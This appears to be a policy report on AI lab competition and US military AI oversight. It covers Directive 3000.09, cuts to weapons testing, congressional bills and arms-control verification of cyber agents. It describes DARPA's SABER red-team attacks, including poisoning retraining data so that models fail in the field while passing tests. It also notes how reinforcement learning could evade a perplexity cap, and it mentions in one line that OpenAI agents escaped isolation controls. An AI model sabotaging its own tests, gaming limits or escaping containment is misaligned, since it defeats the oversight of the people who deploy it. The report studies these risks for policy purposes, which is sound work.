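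### Can companies compete to be safer?

In response to the charge that Anthropic worsens the race, Amodei says the company also starts a "Race to the Top". When a job candidate chooses Anthropic because of some safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become more interested in the practice, and that customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

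Embedded evaluators may be an example. These are outsiders who get nearly the same access as employees, so they can check whether a company keeps its promises. In September, Anthropic committed to having them. By mid-November, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI had brought in METR and three other organisations. Anthropic's example may have encouraged OpenAI, but the accident may have too, and the White House had also called for similar steps.

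Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that Anthropic encourages rivals to build more powerful AI as well as to copy its precautions. He believes those precautions are inadequate, which would make this a bad trade. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the field, but argues that a leader has more influence. Mowshowitz replies that a company can still set an example from second place, which Amodei partly concedes.

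In the November essay, Amodei calls a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But Amodei thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and that the United States can slow China by restricting exports. On this view, competition with China rules out a halt but not a slower pace, and commercial competition is the main obstacle to slowing down.

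### A shared limit

On the day Amodei's second essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Before passing each limit, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises their reasoning that a company that holds back alone can lose ground, but under common rules each company would know what its rivals had to do. Altman and Brockman left open where the first limit should be.

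The suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. As a model reads a passage, it gives a probability to each possible next word. If it gave the actual next word a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another, the geometric mean would be 1/4, and the perplexity would be its inverse, 4. Lower perplexity means better predictions, so a limit would stop developers from going below a set perplexity without further safeguards.

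Kaplan replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), publishing the company's own figures and offering to collaborate. But Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to manipulate, and that a limit based on it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. This matters especially for cyber risks, because a developer could use reinforcement learning to make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text, and so stay within the limit.

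An agreement would also have to be legal. Amodei noted in September that some useful forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" and would need government support. A competition regulator may see companies that jointly delay their products as a cartel, whatever their reasons. Even if it were legal, an agreement among American companies would not bind Z.ai or other Chinese developers.

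## Rules and testing for the military's own systems

Since January 2026, Pentagon contracts for AI have had to allow "any lawful use", so the military's own rules now matter more. The military's main rule on autonomous weapons requires realistic tests and two rounds of approval by senior officials, but it does not apply to cyber tools. President Trump ordered the rule rewritten in June 2026, about a year after the Pentagon halved the staff of its weapons-testing office. Congress has considered stricter rules. The United States and China have talked about human control of military AI, but a promise about cyber agents would be very hard to check.

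### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012. The January 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has chosen. For example, a homing missile that a pilot fires at a particular aircraft is semi-autonomous, while a drone that searches an area and selects which vehicles to hit is autonomous.

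The directive allows both. Michael Horowitz, whose office handled the 2023 update, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023). It also does not require a person to approve each shot. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This could mean that they choose the time and place of the drone's search and leave the individual targets to the software.

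Most autonomous weapons need approval twice:

| | Before formal development | Before use in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under secretaries for policy and for research; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
| Human judgment | The design allows for it | Demonstrations show that it works |
| Testing | A plan for realistic tests | Results from realistic tests |
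| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |
| Corrections | No separate requirement | Proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |

Some systems are exempt, including supervised ones that defend a base or ship against incoming missiles. The deputy defense secretary can also waive the reviews when the military has an urgent need.

Every weapon the directive covers must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask for instructions. Testers must also try it against opponents who adapt, because learning software can perform far worse when the attacker changes, as it did in the simulated networks.

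DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through a review. Outsiders cannot tell whether the directive has ever stopped a weapon or how much time it adds.

### What the directive leaves out

The directive excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities", so ECHOTRIBBLE, the Army's planned platform for attack agents, would need neither approval, no matter how freely its agents chose targets. The laws of war still apply to a cyberattack, and a commander needs authority to launch one. Army Cyber Command has its own guardrails, but it can loosen them without asking three senior officials outside the command.

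There are practical reasons to treat cyber tools differently. Developers may have to change an agent every few days as the target's owners patch their software, and two rounds of senior approval for each major change would take too long. That is a good argument for a faster review, but not for leaving these tools out of the directive.

Software that recommends targets is mostly outside the directive too, as long as a person makes the choice. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain of targeting software as a weapon system in its own right.

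In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, Trump gave the defense secretary 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive. The memorandum also requires a review every year, the directive's first fixed schedule. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending and argued for tighter definitions instead of a complete rewrite. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline.

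Trump's memorandum could support either a looser or a stricter directive. Agencies must remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but they must also make sure that AI is reliable and controllable. Officials had 120 days to submit standard methods for testing it. Trump also rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security, along with its associated guidance, which had told agencies to keep a human in the loop for decisions about using nuclear weapons.

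### Fewer people to do the checking

Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that someone other than a weapon's developers would judge whether it works in combat-like conditions. The office approves test plans for the largest programmes and reports to Congress. Under Directive 3000.09, it also oversees the standards for testing autonomous weapons and for retesting them after changes.

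In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office from 94 people to 46 and ended its contractor support. He said an internal review had found that the office did redundant work that no law required and that slowed the delivery of weapons, and he expected the cut to save $300 million a year. Some of the work probably was duplicated, since the armed services test their own weapons. But a service that has spent ten years on a weapon has a reason to conclude that it works, and the office is meant to provide an independent check. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the cut "reckless and damaging". The Pentagon's 2027 request would reduce the office's budget by two-thirds, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

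Cutting testers may not get weapons to soldiers sooner, because a smaller office with the same number of weapons to test has to examine each one less thoroughly or take longer.

The Pentagon's responsible-AI office is also short of staff. It had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). Officials also told the auditors that AI projects don't always closely follow the Pentagon's own guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The projects the auditors surveyed included work on target recognition.

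### SABER

DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness* (2025) is the solicitation for SABER, a programme to find out how easily an enemy could fool AI on the battlefield. Researchers have already tricked AI models in many ways, but mostly in laboratories, where they could study the model's weights and control its input exactly. A printed pattern that makes a model misread a photograph may fail outdoors, in glare or from a different angle.

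In SABER, a government team attacks vehicles and drones that the military may soon use. Research contractors supply the team's tools, which include printed patterns, misleading inputs, ways into computer networks and electronic interference with sensors. The team starts without passwords, hidden access or a copy of the model weights, so it has to break in as an enemy would.

The programme has two nine-month exercises. In the first, the team tries to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle. In the second, it tries to make small helicopter-type drones fail at missions such as scouting or strikes. The team runs experiments in months one, three, six and nine, and uses only existing tools in the first experiment to provide a baseline.

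The attacks have to work through the AI. Attackers may change the model's weights so that a vehicle steers badly, but they may not take over the steering directly. DARPA's examples include breaking into the data store engineers use for retraining. An attacker could then make a model worse in one environment while it still did well on test ranges, so the usual tests would not detect the damage.

SABER's total budget and results do not appear to be public. Proposals were due in May 2025 and the two exercises would take 18 months if they ran one after the other, so the programme may not have finished. DARPA treats it as an open question whether laboratory attacks would work as well in the field. SABER concentrates on models that recognise and classify things, rather than the generative models behind most current cyber agents, so even complete results would reveal little about whether an enemy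 could turn the Army's network agents against it.

### Why one approval is not enough

A test is evidence about the version tested. A missile built next year should behave much like the one testers fired, but software that keeps learning changes its own weights, so last month's test results may no longer apply to it.

To be 95% confident that a system attacks the wrong target less than once in 1,000 engagements, the Pentagon would need about 3,000 independent trials without a mistake, because a system that fails once in 1,000 would still have a 5% chance (0.999 to the power of 3,000) of passing them all. If the software updates itself every week, testers need another 3,000 trials every week. Simulators can provide that many, but the result then depends on how accurately they reproduce real engagements. Testers also have to recheck the software's old skills, because learning a new task can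 damage them.

The directive requires a new senior review when a weapon's algorithms differ "substantially" from the approved ones, and suitable tests after smaller changes. If 20 updates each alter the software's decision in 1% of situations, no single update looks substantial, but together they could alter it in up to 20%.

The simplest solution is to stop the learning before approval. Engineers freeze the weights, test that version and release improvements as new versions. The disadvantage is delay, a problem DARPA described in 1983, when radar crews had to wait days for new software while the enemy's trick kept working. Freezing the weights is also less effective for agents, which may behave differently after reading new instructions or their own notes.

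Another approach is to let the software keep learning but have a separate, conventional program enforce limits on it, such as a map boundary or a list of permitted network addresses. Testers could then approve the limits once, even if the software's behaviour within them changed. This depends on the limits holding, and in 2026 OpenAI's agents got past the controls meant to isolate them.

### What Congress is considering

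On June 10, 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets Pentagon policy. The draft includes new rules for autonomous weapons and military AI. According to Arms Control Today, it would require that people be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, and that the system record how it selected targets. The Pentagon would collect reports of failures and near misses in one place. The draft would also write the 2023 review process into law, so a defense secretary could not abolish it alone.

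The committee wanted to ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not for choosing nuclear targets. Its draft also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Most of the language came from a bill by two Democrats, Reed and Chris Coons, and the Republican majority accepted it.

In October, Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a bill that would set disclosure rules for companies that sell frontier models to the military. It would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more, according to Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. These companies would have to disclose who has access to their models' weights, any break-ins, and cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without instructions. At least every 90 days, they would have to confirm that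 this information is still accurate. They would have to report an incident such as the theft of weights within 72 hours, and a serious flaw or worrying behaviour within seven days.

Such reports would have informed the Pentagon of accidents like the break-in at Hugging Face. But the seven days start only when the company discovers that the problem is "material", which gives it some room to delay. The threshold could also exclude small contractors that build attack agents. Project Griffin's two awards, for example, fall far below it.

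The Senate's rules for autonomous weapons had to survive negotiations with the House, whose version of the act was friendlier to industry, according to Field (2026) in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated December 8, has sections on the test office's deputy directors and annual reports, a test repository, regional test hubs and autonomy requirements for unmanned ships. No section heading in the part on research and testing mentions human judgment, AI accidents or reports from AI contractors. Those rules could still be elsewhere in the act, so the headings don't show whether Congress dropped them.

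### Washington, Beijing and Geneva

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary, but gave no details. In China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

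Biden and Xi had made a narrower commitment in November 2024. According to both governments' written accounts, they affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers far more, but "involved" could mean that people approve every attack, or that they approve a plan that software then carries out for a week.

Countries have also discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The talks require consensus, so a single government can block a decision. In September 2026, US and Russian opposition raised doubts about whether the countries would agree on rules (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called for a binding treaty by the end of that year. Because the convention concerns conventional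 weapons, even an agreement might not cover an agent that shuts down a power grid.

### Counting missiles and checking agents

Arms control has worked best for things that inspectors can count. Under the New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, the United States and Russia could each deploy at most 1,550 nuclear warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. They exchanged lists of these weapons and could each make 18 inspections a year until Russia suspended its participation in 2023. They could also use satellites to see missile silos and submarines in port.

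A cyber agent is a set of files. A 30-gigabyte model takes four minutes to copy over an ordinary gigabit connection, so an inspector who watches a government delete one can't know how many copies remain. The inspector also can't tell from the files whether the model is meant for attack or defence, because it can be used for either.

A promise to keep humans in control is even harder to check. An operator could require approval for every command during an inspection and switch off that requirement afterwards. After an attack, the victim would have to find out who was responsible and then whether a person had approved the attack, and the attacker would hold the records of any approval.

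Inspection can also make a cyber weapon useless, whereas a missile still works after an inspector has counted it. If American officials showed a Chinese inspector an exploit, China could patch the flaw the same day, so both governments would refuse to show their best tools.

Some limits would be easier to monitor. Large data centres are visible from space and use a lot of electricity, so governments could watch for the biggest training projects. They could also agree not to attack hospitals or nuclear command systems. An attack would at least give the victim evidence that somebody had broken the agreement, even if the culprit was hard to identify. The incident channel that the United States announced in September could help after such an attack, because a government whose agent had escaped could warn the other side before it retaliated.

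### Speed against reliability

The White House blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" while rivals adopted military AI with little regard for human oversight. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force who likewise rejected "a slow-moving bureaucracy". Delay can get soldiers killed. If an enemy changes its drones every two months and a review takes six, the approved defence arrives three changes late.

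A week after Trump's memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth to warn against a rushed update. Gallego (2026) feared that weaker safeguards would lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. An ally might then close its bases or airspace to US forces, so an adversary would have a reason to trick a hastily approved system into causing such an accident.

The US Navy hardly tested its Mark 14 torpedo with live warheads before the Second World War, partly because torpedoes were expensive. As a result, it went to war with a torpedo that ran too deep and often failed to explode, and it took almost two years to fix the problems. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. The Patriot was designed to react to missiles faster than people can, so its crews had little time to notice a mistake.

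The Pentagon could speed up its reviews without lowering its standards by hiring more testers. It could also match the depth of each review to the damage a mistake would do. A quick check may be enough for a program that only recommends patches, because a person can reject a bad one. An agent that copies itself through an enemy's network and rarely reports back needs much more testing beforehand, since the Army may have no way to stop it later.
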